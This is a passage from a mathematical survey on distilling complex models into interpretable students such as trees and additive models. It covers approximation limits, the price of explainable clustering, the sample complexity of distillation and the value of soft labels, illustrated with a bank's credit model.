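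Pairwise tables may not be enough. Hegland and Pestov consider the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ on inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The best approximation by functions of at most $n - 1$ inputs each is zero, so a student that includes every interaction except the one among all $n$ inputs explains nothing. They also show that simple students can approximate a smooth teacher well when each of many inputs contributes a little. For the teacher $\exp(-\sum_i x_i^2/n)$ with 30 such inputs, they bound the root-mean-square error by 0.21 for a constant student and 0.03 for an additive one.

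In practice, low-order terms often explain most of the variance in a model's output. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) approximated models trained on six tabular data sets, using main effects and sometimes pairwise interactions. For neural networks and boosted tree ensembles, the approximations explained between 85% and 99% of the variance in the models' outputs. On a superconductivity data set with 81 inputs, main effects alone explained 89% for the neural network and 86% for the ensemble. Some of the shortfall comes from the fitting method, which recovered only 94% of the variance of a neural additive model on California housing data, even though that model has no interactions.

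### Correlated inputs

Inputs are rarely independent. An applicant's age and years in the same job, for example, tend to rise together. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are still $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability but have correlation $\rho$. The best additive student for the same teacher is now $x_1 + x_2 + c\rho$, which explains

$$\frac{2}{2 + c^2(1-\rho)}$$

of the variance. At $c = 2$ this share rises from one third without correlation to 71% at $\rho = 0.8$.

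Averaging no longer produces this student. When $x_1 = 1$, the average of $x_2$ is $\rho$, so the main effect computed for $x_1$ includes part of the effect of $x_2$ and becomes $(1+\rho)x_1$. Similarly, the main effect of $x_2$ becomes $(1+\rho)x_2$. The resulting student counts the shared part twice and explains only 26% of the variance at $c = 2$ and $\rho = 0.8$.

Even with the right main effects, the bank can't split the variance neatly between the inputs, because the terms $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 each but their sum has variance 3.6. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the terms are all uncorrelated only when the inputs are independent. The paper still obtains a unique decomposition by requiring only that each term is uncorrelated with the terms for smaller subsets of its own inputs. This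 result doesn't cover inputs that determine one another exactly or nearly so. For example, if $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, then $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ always have the same value, so no data can distinguish them.

Ferrere and colleagues give explicit formulas for the terms when inputs are dependent, but they assume that the probability density stays above some positive minimum for every combination of inputs in their range. A bank's data would violate this assumption if they included age and years in the current job, because no twenty-year-old has held a job for thirty years.

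The bank could also calculate the terms as if its inputs were independent. Hegland and Pestov prove that the resulting squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the best possible. Here $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of an input's true probability to its probability under independence, multiplied by the largest value of the inverse ratio. In the example with $\rho = 0.8$, $\kappa = 1.8 \times 5 = 9$. The squared error is actually 2.8 times the best possible, because this method gives $x_1 + x_2$ and misses only the constant.

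### Decision trees and parity

A decision tree with four leaves can reproduce any teacher that has two yes-or-no inputs, however the inputs interact. Trees have trouble when the answer depends on many inputs at once. The extreme case is parity, where the teacher outputs "yes" if the number of ones among $n$ bits is odd.

The path to a leaf at depth less than $n$ skips at least one bit. We can pair the inputs that reach the leaf so that the two in each pair differ only in that bit. One has odd parity and the other even, so either label is right on exactly half of these inputs. Since this holds at every leaf, any tree of depth less than $n$ is right exactly half the time on uniformly random inputs.

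A tree that computes parity exactly must therefore read all $n$ bits on every path, which takes $2^n$ leaves, or 1,024 for 10 bits and over a million for 20. A tree that reads every bit on only some paths can be smaller, but with $s$ leaves it is right on at most $1/2 + s/2^{n+1}$ of the inputs, which is about 50.05% for 20 bits and 1,000 leaves.

In the trichotomy of Bressan and colleagues, parity of $n$ bits is still uniformly interpretable, since a tree of depth $n$ can always compute it. The difficulty of computing parity also depends on which tests the tree can use. *An inequality for the Fourier spectrum of parity decision trees* (Blais, 2015) studies trees whose tests can take the parity of any set of bits, so a single test computes the parity of all $n$. Small trees with ordinary tests also fail on more natural tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

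### Linear classifiers and tree ensembles

Trees can approximate a linear classifier well if no input lies close to its decision boundary. Suppose the inputs $x_i$ are $1$ or $-1$ and the classifier outputs the sign $y$ of $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with weights whose absolute values add up to 1. The classifier has margin $\gamma$ if this sum is at least $\gamma$ away from zero on every input that occurs. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) proves bounds on tree size for data with a margin.

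A short calculation explains why a margin helps. On every input, $\sum_i w_i\,y x_i \ge \gamma$, so the same holds on average under any distribution. The left-hand side is then a weighted sum of the correlations between single inputs and the answer, so at least one correlation has size $\gamma$ or more. A test of that one input, with the better labelling, is right with probability at least $1/2 + \gamma/2$. The boosting bound of the previous section, with depth-1 trees and an advantage of $\gamma/2$, gives a tree with fidelity error at most $\epsilon$ and depth about

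$$\frac{2}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\epsilon}$$

For a margin of $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the depth bound is 32, even if the classifier has a million inputs. For a margin of 0.2, it is 196. A single vote can decide a majority vote of 31 bits, so the margin is $1/31$ and the bound exceeds 7,500, although depth 31 is enough to read every vote.

If the teacher is a tree ensemble, running its trees one after another, as in the voting argument above, gives a single tree with identical outputs. Ten trees with eight leaves each could produce $8^{10}$ leaves, or about a billion. Many of these are redundant or impossible to reach, so the minimal tree that Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm finds can be much smaller, but it can still be enormous. For example, an ensemble of 31 trees with one question each has only 62 leaves, but it takes a majority vote of 31 inputs, and a single tree needs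 the 600 million leaves mentioned earlier to compute that.

A tree can approximate a smooth teacher with numerical outputs by dividing the inputs into a grid and giving each cell a constant value. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) calculates how fine the grid must be. If every input lies between 0 and 1 and the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the construction uses 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten to keep every error below 0.1.

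### Teachers that depend on few inputs

Some teachers are simple because most of their inputs have little effect on the answer. The influence of a yes-or-no input is the probability that flipping it changes the teacher's answer, when all inputs are independent and uniformly random. The total influence $I$ is the sum of the influences of all inputs. In the parity of $n$ bits, every input has influence 1, so $I = n$. In a majority vote of 31 bits, flipping one bit changes the result only if the other 30 are tied, which has probability 0.144, so $I$ is about 4.5.

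A junta on $k$ inputs has total influence at most $k$. Friedgut proved a partial converse in 1998. For every teacher with total influence $I$, some junta on $2^{O(I/\epsilon)}$ inputs has fidelity error at most $\epsilon$, where the $O$ hides a constant factor. This bound does not depend on the teacher's number of inputs. *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's* (Keller and Lifshitz, 2017) starts from Friedgut's result.

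The exponential makes the bound grow quickly as the allowed error shrinks. A version in *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences* gives about $I e^{I/(2\epsilon)}$ inputs for a mean squared error of $\epsilon$, ignoring a correction that vanishes as $\epsilon$ shrinks. For $I = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is about 44,000 inputs, and halving $\epsilon$ raises it to about 970 million. The bound is useless for a bank's model with thirty inputs and can help only when the teacher has a huge number of them.

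Friedgut also found teachers that need exponentially many inputs, so a better proof can't remove the exponential in general. Teachers that are linear classifiers need far fewer. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) proves that a junta on $I^2 \cdot \mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon)$ inputs is enough for them, and that the junta can itself be a linear classifier.

Low total influence does not guarantee a small tree. The Tribes function, an example in *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026), divides $n$ voters into small groups and outputs "yes" if at least one group votes "yes" unanimously. Its total influence grows only like $\log n$, and all voters share it equally, so each has influence of order $(\log n)/n$. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* proves that if a tree of depth $d$ computes a teacher that outputs "yes" about half the time, some input has influence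 of at least order $1/d$. A tree that computes Tribes exactly must therefore have depth of at least order $n/\log n$, so it reads at least that many votes on some paths.

Friedgut's theorem also helps little with teachers that rarely output "yes", such as fraud detectors. If the detector flags 1% of cases, a student that never flags anything has a fidelity error of only 1%. Keller and Lifshitz therefore allow an error of at most $\epsilon\mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of "yes" outputs. They prove that if the total influence is close to the minimum possible for that $\mu$, a list of "and" rules achieves this error. Their bound on the list's length is doubly exponential in $1/\epsilon$, so the list can be very long.

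These results assume yes-or-no inputs, while many of a bank's inputs are numbers. *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (2026) extends them by writing each number in binary and applying Friedgut's theorem to the digits. This works when the teacher's answer switches at most once as any one number rises. Later digits then matter less and less, so each number adds only limited influence.

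### Replacing clusters with a tree

In clustering, researchers have found nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how much a tree loses. The teacher is a set of $k$ centres that assigns each point, such as a customer, to the nearest centre. The student is a tree with $k$ leaves, one per cluster, and each of its splits compares a single feature with a threshold. $k$-medians minimises the total distance from points to their centres, with each distance summed over the features, and $k$-means minimises the total squared distance. The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio of the best tree's total to that of the best unrestricted clustering.

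Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, give the best known upper bounds and a nearly matching lower bound for $k$-medians:

| | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-medians | $1 + H_{k-1}$ | $(1 - o(1)) \ln k$ |
| $k$-means | $O(k \ln \ln k)$ | $\Omega(k)$ |

Here $H_{k-1} = 1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/(k-1)$, which is close to $\ln k$ for large $k$, $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero, and $\Omega(k)$ means at least a constant times $k$. For ten clusters, the tree's $k$-medians objective is at most 3.83 times that of the best clustering.

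A simple algorithm achieves the $k$-medians bound on average by repeatedly picking a random threshold that separates some of the remaining centres, until each centre has its own leaf. The harmonic sum arises, for example, when a customer is at distance 1 from the nearest centre and at a large distance $D$ from each of the others, with every centre in the direction of a different feature. Each cut separates the customer from one centre, with probability proportional to that centre's distance. When $j$ distant centres remain, the next cut separates the customer from the nearest centre with probability $1/(1 + jD)$, or about $1/(jD)$, and the customer then ends up at distance $D$. The expected extra distance is about $1/j$ at each step, and these add up to $H_{k-1}$. Gupta and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of centres is worse for the algorithm.

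For $k$-means, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\ln \ln k$, ignoring constants, which is about 1.5 for a hundred clusters and 2.6 for a million. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) still lists the same upper bound. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is tight.

Real data may be much easier than the worst case. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that a tree can nearly match the $k$-medians objective of the best unrestricted clustering when the clusters are well separated along single features and have few outliers. More flexible trees can reproduce any $k$-means clustering exactly, but *SpEx* (2025) notes that the result is arguably harder to explain.

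### Shorter descriptions

Rao looks for a limit that applies to every student class, and measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A student with a shorter program than the teacher's shortest must differ from the teacher on at least one input, because otherwise the student's program would also compute the teacher. Program length is different from readability in a given class, since parity has a one-line program but any decision tree that computes it is large.

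Several of Rao's attempts to quantify the difference are false as stated. According to one theorem, if the teacher is a random yes-or-no function on $n$ bits, every student whose program is shorter than about $2^n - n$ bits has a fidelity error of at least $1/4$. But a student can store three quarters of the teacher's answers in about $0.75 \times 2^n$ bits and output "no" for the rest, which gives an error of about $1/8$. Rao's proof works only up to about $0.18 \times 2^n$ bits, or 189,000 bits for $n = 20$. Two other results give a positive minimum error for every teacher whose output changes at a limited rate. One fails for a constant teacher, which a constant student matches exactly, and the other, which concerns linear students, fails for a linear teacher.

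The basic theorem puts no lower limit on how often the student and teacher disagree. Suppose the bank's network follows a short rule but gives the opposite answer on 1,000 applications chosen at random from the $2^{960}$ possible ones. Describing these exceptions takes about 950,000 bits, so a student that follows only the rule is far shorter than the teacher. Its fidelity error is about $10^{-286}$ on uniformly random applications and 100% on a population made up of those 1,000 applications.

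## How many samples does distillation need?

Even when a faithful student exists, the distiller has to find it using only a sample of unlabelled inputs from the population. Boix-Adserà works out how large this sample must be when computing time is unlimited. If the student class can match the teacher to any accuracy, 300 inputs are enough for a fidelity error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, however complicated the two classes are. If every student sometimes disagrees with the teacher, the distiller may need millions.

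### When students can match the teacher exactly

In a perfect distillation problem, some algorithm can achieve any error $\epsilon > 0$ with any failure probability $\delta > 0$ under any distribution, always choosing its student from the same fixed class.

If there are only $N$ possible inputs, this assumption implies that distillation needs no samples. Under the uniform distribution, a student that disagrees with the teacher on even one input has an error of at least $1/N$, so a student that meets a target error of $1/(2N)$ must agree with the teacher everywhere. The student class therefore contains the teacher's function, and the distiller can return it.

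If the inputs form an infinite list, the same argument gives, for every $m$, a student $g_m$ that agrees with the teacher on the first $m$ inputs. The distiller draws $n$ samples, takes $m$ to be the position of the sample furthest down the list, and returns $g_m$.

This student can only be wrong on inputs beyond position $m$, so its error exceeds $\epsilon$ only if those inputs have a total probability above $\epsilon$. Let $M$ be the last position with more than $\epsilon$ of the probability beyond it. The distiller fails only if all $n$ samples fall within the first $M$ positions, and the chance of that is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n \le e^{-\epsilon n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

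$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is $2.996/0.01$, or 300 samples.

The bank needed about 18,450 applications to measure a tree's fidelity error to within 0.01. The number is much lower here because the returned student agrees with the teacher on the whole sample. A student with an error above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of agreeing with the teacher on all of 300 random inputs.

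No algorithm can do much better in general. Boix-Adserà considers a teacher that outputs "no" for every natural number and students that output "no" up to some threshold and "yes" above it. If the distribution puts probability $1 - \epsilon$ on the number 1 and $\epsilon$ on one enormous number, a small sample probably won't include the enormous number, and the distillation algorithm then cannot determine how high the threshold must be.

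### Why 300 samples promise less than they seem to

The student class affects what the distiller returns, even though it does not appear in the formula. In the earlier example, the teacher labels even numbers "yes", and the trees can only test whether $x$ equals a particular number, such as 7. The class of all finite trees over these tests has infinite VC dimension, so no finite number of labelled examples is enough to learn it. Distillation takes only 300 samples, because for any finite set of numbers, some finite tree labels them all correctly. But if the largest number in the sample is ten million, the returned tree checks five million even numbers one by one.

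The assumption of an exact match on every finite set of inputs is also very strong. The bank has a finite number of possible applications, $2^{960}$, so depth-4 trees can match its network to any accuracy under every distribution only if the network already computes a depth-4 tree. Otherwise the theorem does not apply. When it does apply, no data are necessary, and the only difficulty is the computation needed to write the tree down.

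The result also doesn't apply if the student class grows as the allowed error shrinks. For example, it doesn't cover a bank that would accept a student of depth 4 for an error of 5% and depth 8 for an error of 1%, as Boix-Adserà points out. But if a teacher is uniformly interpretable in the sense of Bressan and colleagues, some constant depth $\kappa$ is enough for every allowed error, so on a countable input space 300 samples are enough however large $\kappa$ is.

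Boix-Adserà sees the result as support for large companies training models on huge amounts of data and smaller organisations distilling them cheaply. The theorem supports this only when the smaller organisation's student class contains such exact matches. Distillation can also need many samples when computing time is limited. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) proves that a student network trained only on its teacher's outputs can need on the order of $d^{k-1}$ samples to learn the parity of $k$ out of $d$ bits, which is a million for $d = 100$ and $k = 4$.

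### When every student makes mistakes

Suppose the bank wants a student with a single income threshold, and its applicants have low, middle or high incomes. The network approves the low group, because of a subsidised scheme, and the high group, but refuses the middle group. A single threshold gets at least one group wrong. If the middle group is the largest, the best student misclassifies the smaller of the other two. The distiller knows every decision the network would make, but it still has to estimate whether the low or the high group is smaller.

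*Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time* (Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) uses three points on a line in this way to prove a lower bound for linear classifiers. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2,270 samples. It grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, so making the error ten times smaller raises the bound a hundredfold.

Boix-Adserà combines many such choices into one problem. The inputs form $m$ pairs, and the teacher answers "no" to every input. Every student answers "yes" to exactly one input in each pair, so it makes one mistake per pair. One input in each pair is rarer than the other, and the best student always answers "yes" to the rarer one, so the distiller has to work out from the sample which one that is.

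For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the proof assigns the common input 85% of its pair's probability and the rare one 15%. The best student has an error of 15%, and each pair in which the distiller picks the wrong input adds $0.7/m$ to the error. To keep its student within one percentage point of the best, the distiller can be wrong in at most one pair out of 70.

The resulting lower bound is

$$n \ge \frac{m}{20000\,\epsilon^2}$$

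for any $\epsilon$ up to 0.01. With two million inputs, or a million pairs, that is 500,000 samples. The paper states the theorem for every failure probability up to $1/2$, but the proof covers only those below $1/70$.

The true number in this example is several times higher. After 500,000 samples, about 61% of the pairs have not appeared. The distiller has to guess on those pairs and will get about half of them wrong, which adds 21 percentage points of error. It takes about 3.6 million samples just to make the unseen pairs rare enough.

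The teacher in this construction is a constant function that the distiller knows completely, so all the difficulty comes from the unknown distribution, and the distiller has no advantage over an ordinary learner who sees the labels. On a finite input space, the number of samples needed for agnostic learning grows at most linearly with the number of possible inputs. The same upper bound applies to agnostic distillation, because a distiller can always run a learning algorithm.

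### Zero, $1/\epsilon$ or $1/\epsilon^2$

Ben-David and Ben-David had already studied this problem for arbitrary teacher functions in *Learning a Classifier When the Labeling Is Known* (2011). Their learner knows the correct label of every input and looks for the best classifier in a given class. They prove that for every class of finite VC dimension, the number of samples needed is zero, of order $1/\epsilon$, or at least of order $1/\epsilon^2$.

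Most useful student classes need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. This holds for any class whose students can give either answer on any single input but cannot produce every pattern of answers on larger sets. Take a smallest set of inputs with a pattern that no student can produce, and suppose the teacher's answers follow that pattern. The set has at least two inputs, and because it is a smallest one, for each input some student is wrong on that input and right on all the others. The best student is wrong only on the rarest input, and if two inputs are almost equally rare, telling which is rarer takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. The three income groups are such a set for a single threshold, and depth-4 trees have larger ones.

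Ben-David and Ben-David also proved that for some classes of infinite VC dimension, no finite number of samples is enough. The paired inputs give an example if there are infinitely many pairs. The lower bound grows with the number of pairs the distribution is concentrated on, and that number can be arbitrarily large.

Distillation needs many of these samples because the student must belong to a particular class. *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) considers learners that do not know the labelling function. It describes classes of VC dimension $d$ for which about $d/\epsilon$ samples are enough if the learner may return any function, but at least on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ are needed if it must return a member of the class. A distiller already has a function with no error, the teacher, and its entire task is to replace it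 with a member of the class.

The rate improves if some student almost matches the teacher. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) proves this for a simplified model of language models, in which a generator writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method trains several generators on random resamples of $n$ worked examples, combines them by a vote on each token, and distils the ensemble into a single generator from the same class. A text counts as wrong if any token differs. For texts of 1,000 tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, the ensemble has 16 members. With 10,000 worked examples, about 161,000 further prompts without answers are enough for a single generator whose guaranteed error is of the same order as the ensemble's.

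The proof assumes that the class contains the true generator, which disagrees with the ensemble only where the ensemble is wrong and is therefore a nearly perfect student. With n prompts, the extra error from sampling then falls almost as fast as 1/n, instead of 1/√n. But the bound also includes five times the ensemble's own error. That term adds little when the ensemble is wrong on 0.1% of texts, but a bank whose best tree disagrees on 7% of applicants would learn very little from a bound of this form.

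### Students that the distiller can ignore

Distillation can need far fewer samples than the VC dimension of the student class suggests, because some students are never worth choosing. If student $h$ is wrong only on inputs where student $g$ is also wrong, then $h$ is at least as good as $g$ under every distribution, and the distiller can drop $g$. The students that remain form the Pareto frontier.

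Boix-Adserà measures the VC dimension of the frontier's error patterns, where an error pattern marks the inputs on which a student disagrees with the teacher. More precisely, he considers every subset of students that contains, for each student in the class, one at least as good, and takes the smallest VC dimension among these subsets. With $V$ as the largest such value over all the teachers, agnostic distillation takes at most

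$$\frac{C}{\epsilon^2}\left(V + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

samples, where $C$ is a constant.

For example, suppose there are a million types of application, the network refuses all of them, and the student class contains every rule that approves at least one of types A and B. The VC dimension of this class is 999,999. But only two students are worth considering, the one that approves only A and the one that approves only B, so $V = 1$. The distiller has to compare only how common the two types are. In the construction with paired inputs, by contrast, every student makes one mistake per pair, so no student is at least as good as another everywhere. The frontier is therefore the whole class, and $V = m$.

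But a large $V$ does not always mean that distillation needs many samples. In Boix-Adserà's counterexample, the inputs are three infinite lists of numbered items, and the teacher outputs "no" on all of them. Some students output "yes" on only one item, which is on the third list. A distiller that needs an error below 1% with 95% confidence can pick one of the first 2,000 such students at random, without any data. The student's error is the probability of its "yes" item, and at most 100 items can have a probability of 1% or more, so the pick fails at most 5% of the time.

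The other students in the counterexample are meant to complicate the frontier. Each outputs "yes" on some set of items from the first list and on one item from the second. The paper combines every set with every item on the second list and claims that no student is at least as good as another. This is false, because a student with a smaller set is better than one with a larger set if both have the same second-list item. The example works if the sets are finite and each is paired with its own item on the second list. $V$ is then infinite, even though distillation needs no samples.

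### Why no dimension settles the question

No other quantity like the VC dimension can determine the number of samples needed for every pair of classes. Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that agnostic distillation is equivalent to a problem called EMX ("estimating the maximum"). In the yes-or-no form of EMX, the learner has a family of sets and a sample from an unknown distribution, and must find a set whose probability is close to the largest in the family. In distillation, each set consists of the inputs on which one student agrees with the teacher.

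*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017) studies the family of all finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1, for distributions that put all their probability on a countable set. This can be restated as a distillation problem in which the teacher outputs "no" for every number, and each student outputs "no" on a finite set and "yes" elsewhere. For any $\epsilon > 0$, some student has error below $\epsilon$, because some finite set has probability greater than $1 - \epsilon$.

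If the inputs were natural numbers, the distiller could include every number up to the largest in its sample, and 300 samples would be enough. This method fails for the numbers between 0 and 1 because no list contains them all, so the distiller has to guess which unseen numbers matter. Whether any finite number of samples is enough depends on how large the set of real numbers is compared with other infinite sets. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, leaves that size open. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) explains that one can therefore neither prove nor disprove from these axioms that the family is learnable.

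As the 2017 paper proves, this means that no dimension with a property called finite character can be finite for exactly the classes that are learnable in the EMX sense. A dimension has finite character if, whenever it is at least a given size, a finite number of inputs and functions is enough to show it. VC dimension has this property. For example, three inputs and eight functions that label them in all eight ways show that a class has VC dimension at least 3.

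Several other learning problems have the same difficulty, including versions of bandit learning, in which the learner sees feedback only for the option it chose. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) adds one in which the class has a VC dimension of only two. The EMX result has little practical importance for the bank because its proof relies on an uncountable set of inputs, whereas a computer can store only finitely many different applications.

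### How large a tree can the data support?

For a particular finite student class, the bank can get a usable bound by counting. Suppose it wants to compare $K$ trees on the same $n$ applications. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one tree's measured error is off by more than $t$, and adding up these chances for all $K$ trees gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

With $t = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives about 18,450 samples for one tree, as before, and about 53,000 for a thousand trees. The bank can therefore choose safely among a thousand trees with less than three times the data it needs for one.

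The same calculation covers all trees of a given size. Let the bank describe each applicant by 100 yes-or-no features, and consider trees with $s$ questions. There are at most $4^s$ ways to arrange the questions in a tree, $100^s$ ways to choose their features, and $2^{s+1}$ ways to label the leaves. The number of trees is therefore at most

$$4^s \cdot 100^s \cdot 2^{s+1} = 2 \cdot 800^s$$

For 15 questions this is about $7 \times 10^{43}$, but only its logarithm, about 101, enters the bound.

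If every measured error is within $t$ of the true one, the tree that fits the sample best is at most $2t$ worse than the best tree in the class. With $\delta = 0.05$, the estimation error is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 80 + 2s\ln 800}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{8.8 + 13.4\,s}{n}}$$

For 15 questions and an estimation error of 0.01, this requires about 2.1 million applications. If the network itself computed a tree of this size, an ordinary learner would need only about 10,400 labelled examples, by the bound $\ln(K/\delta)/\epsilon$ in Krishnamurthy's (2017) lecture notes on learning theory, and a distiller would need none. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) also uses a bound for finite classes to decide how many black-box outputs to sample before scoring surrogate trees.

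With this bound, the bank can calculate how approximation error and estimation error trade off as trees grow. Suppose the best tree with $s$ questions disagrees with the network on a fraction $0.3/\sqrt{s}$ of applicants. Adding the two errors gives these bounds on the fidelity error:

| Questions | Approximation error | Total, $n$ = 10,000 | Total, $n$ = 100,000 | Total, $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
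| 7 | 11.3% | **21.5%** | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| 15 | 7.7% | 22.2% | 12.3% | 9.2% |
| 31 | 5.4% | 26.0% | **11.9%** | 7.4% |
| 63 | 3.8% | 33.0% | 13.0% | **6.7%** |
| 127 | 2.7% | 44.0% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

The best size in the table rises from 7 to 31 to 63 questions as the sample grows. If any size is allowed, the best size is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times more data supports a tree about ten times as large. This rate depends on how quickly the approximation error falls as the tree grows. If the network computed the parity of 20 of the features, every tree in the table would be wrong about half the time, and the smallest would have the lowest bound at every sample size.

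A bank that has a million old applications and can fit only 15 questions on the page would gain little from more data, because approximation error accounts for 7.7 of the 9.2 percentage points. With only 10,000 applications, a tree of 127 questions has a much worse guarantee than a tree of 15, even though the larger tree can represent the network more closely.

These bounds hold for every possible network and population, so they are usually pessimistic, and larger trees may work better than the table suggests. The bank can check by fitting one tree of each size and comparing the five on about 26,500 fresh applications, which is enough to measure all five errors to within 0.01. The bounds also assume that the bank finds the best-fitting tree of each size, which can take a very long time to compute. They do not guarantee that a second sample would produce the same tree.

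### When interpretability costs accuracy

The same trade-off applies when the bank trains a simple model directly on repayment records, so that errors are measured against actual repayments instead of the network's predictions. Some researchers report that interpretable models are less accurate, and others find that they do just as well or better. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both can be right. They assume only that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable, without defining the term themselves, and they compare the best-fitting model overall with the best-fitting interpretable one.

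Restricting the choice to interpretable models can raise the approximation error but never lower it, because the larger class already includes the best interpretable model. The restriction can also lower the estimation error, because a smaller class is less able to fit chance patterns in the sample. Accuracy improves only if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

The table illustrates both outcomes if we treat its numbers as errors against the true labels. Suppose the bank considers trees with up to 15 questions interpretable and would otherwise allow up to 127. With 10,000 repayment records, the restriction lowers the error bound from 44.0% to 22.2%. With a million, it raises the bound from 6.8% to 9.2%. With unlimited data, the loss is five percentage points, all from the difference in approximation error. The loss would be zero if some interpretable model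 were as accurate as the best model overall.

A class's VC dimension can overstate how much data is needed to learn it. Dziugaite and colleagues note that a class with a huge or even infinite VC dimension may behave like a small one on a given population. In that case, restricting the class to interpretable models reduces estimation error only slightly, which does little to offset any loss in approximation.

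The interpretable class can have the larger estimation error even though it is smaller. If the complex class contains an almost perfect model, its estimation error can fall like $c/n$, where $c$ measures the capacity of the class, such as its VC dimension. If every interpretable model makes a substantial number of mistakes, the estimation error for that class may fall only like $\sqrt{c_I/n}$, where $c_I$ is its smaller capacity. For example, if $c = 10{,}000$ and $c_I = 100$, and we ignore constants, then with 100,000 examples the complex class has an estimation error of 10% and the interpretable class 3.2%. At a million examples both are at 1%, and at ten million the complex class has the smaller error, 0.1% against 0.32%.

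This analysis requires choosing which models count as interpretable without using the training data. A bank violates this condition if it looks at its fitted trees and then decides which ones seem sensible, though it could base that decision on separate data. The analysis also assumes that interpretability is a yes-or-no property on which everyone agrees. A complex model can still count as interpretable if it has a faithful simple surrogate. For example, the bank could keep using a neural network but accept only networks that a sparse linear model can approximate well.

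Distillation gives the bank another way to get an accurate simple model when repayment records are scarce. Urner and colleagues train a complex model on the labelled data, use it to label many unlabelled inputs, and fit the simple model to those. If the complex model is wrong on 1% of cases and the second step adds at most one percentage point of estimation error, the simple model's error is within three percentage points of the lowest in its class. The complex model's mistakes count twice because they can make the best simple model look worse and a different one look better.

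This saves labelled data if the complex class contains a model with zero error. The number of labelled examples then grows roughly like $1/\epsilon$, whereas learning a linear classifier directly can take on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$. For a complex class of VC dimension 1,000, a simple class of VC dimension 100 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 100,000 labelled examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures are much less favourable with the explicit constants included, and the theorem requires about 9.5 billion unlabelled inputs for the second step. No model of the bank's data has zero error either, because loan repayment also depends on illness, divorce and other events that no application form records.

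## How much do the teacher's probabilities help the student?

A bank's network usually computes a probability, such as a 20% risk of default, before it approves or refuses an application. A student can often learn from far fewer examples if it receives these probabilities, called soft labels, instead of only the final answers. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculate the reduction for a teacher with $S$ possible inputs and $A$ possible labels.

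The teacher assigns a probability to every label for every input, and the student is a lookup table that approximates these probabilities. The student's error on one input is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The overall error is the average over the input distribution. The student learns from $n$ random inputs. The last column of the table uses $S = 1{,}000$, $A = 50$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

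| What the student receives with each input | Worst-case error, up to constants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a label drawn from the teacher's probabilities | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ | 0.22 |
| that label and its probability | $SA/n$ | 0.05 |
| the probabilities of all labels | $S/n$ | 0.001 |

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a student can achieve these errors for every teacher and every input distribution, and no method can guarantee smaller ones. Reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 20 million inputs with sampled labels alone, 1 million if each label comes with its probability, and 20,000 with full soft labels.

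AI companies have offered all three kinds of access. According to Zhao and Zhu, OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 returned only text in 2023, while an earlier interface for GPT-3 also returned the log-probability of each piece of generated text. With an open model such as GPT-2, anyone can compute all the probabilities.

### Where the savings come from

With sampled labels, the student has to estimate probabilities by counting. If the million inputs are spread evenly, each of the 1,000 possible inputs appears about 1,000 times. If the teacher gives all 50 labels a probability of 2%, the student's estimate of each is off by 0.35 percentage points on average, and half the sum of these errors is 0.088. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

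If each label comes with its probability, the student needs to see a label only once to get its exact probability, so only unseen labels cause errors. Suppose 49 labels have a probability of 0.1% each. After 1,000 draws, each has a 37% chance of still being unseen, so the unseen labels together hold about 1.8% of the probability on average. The student can compute this total by subtracting the probabilities of the seen labels from 1, but it can't determine how the total is divided among the unseen labels.

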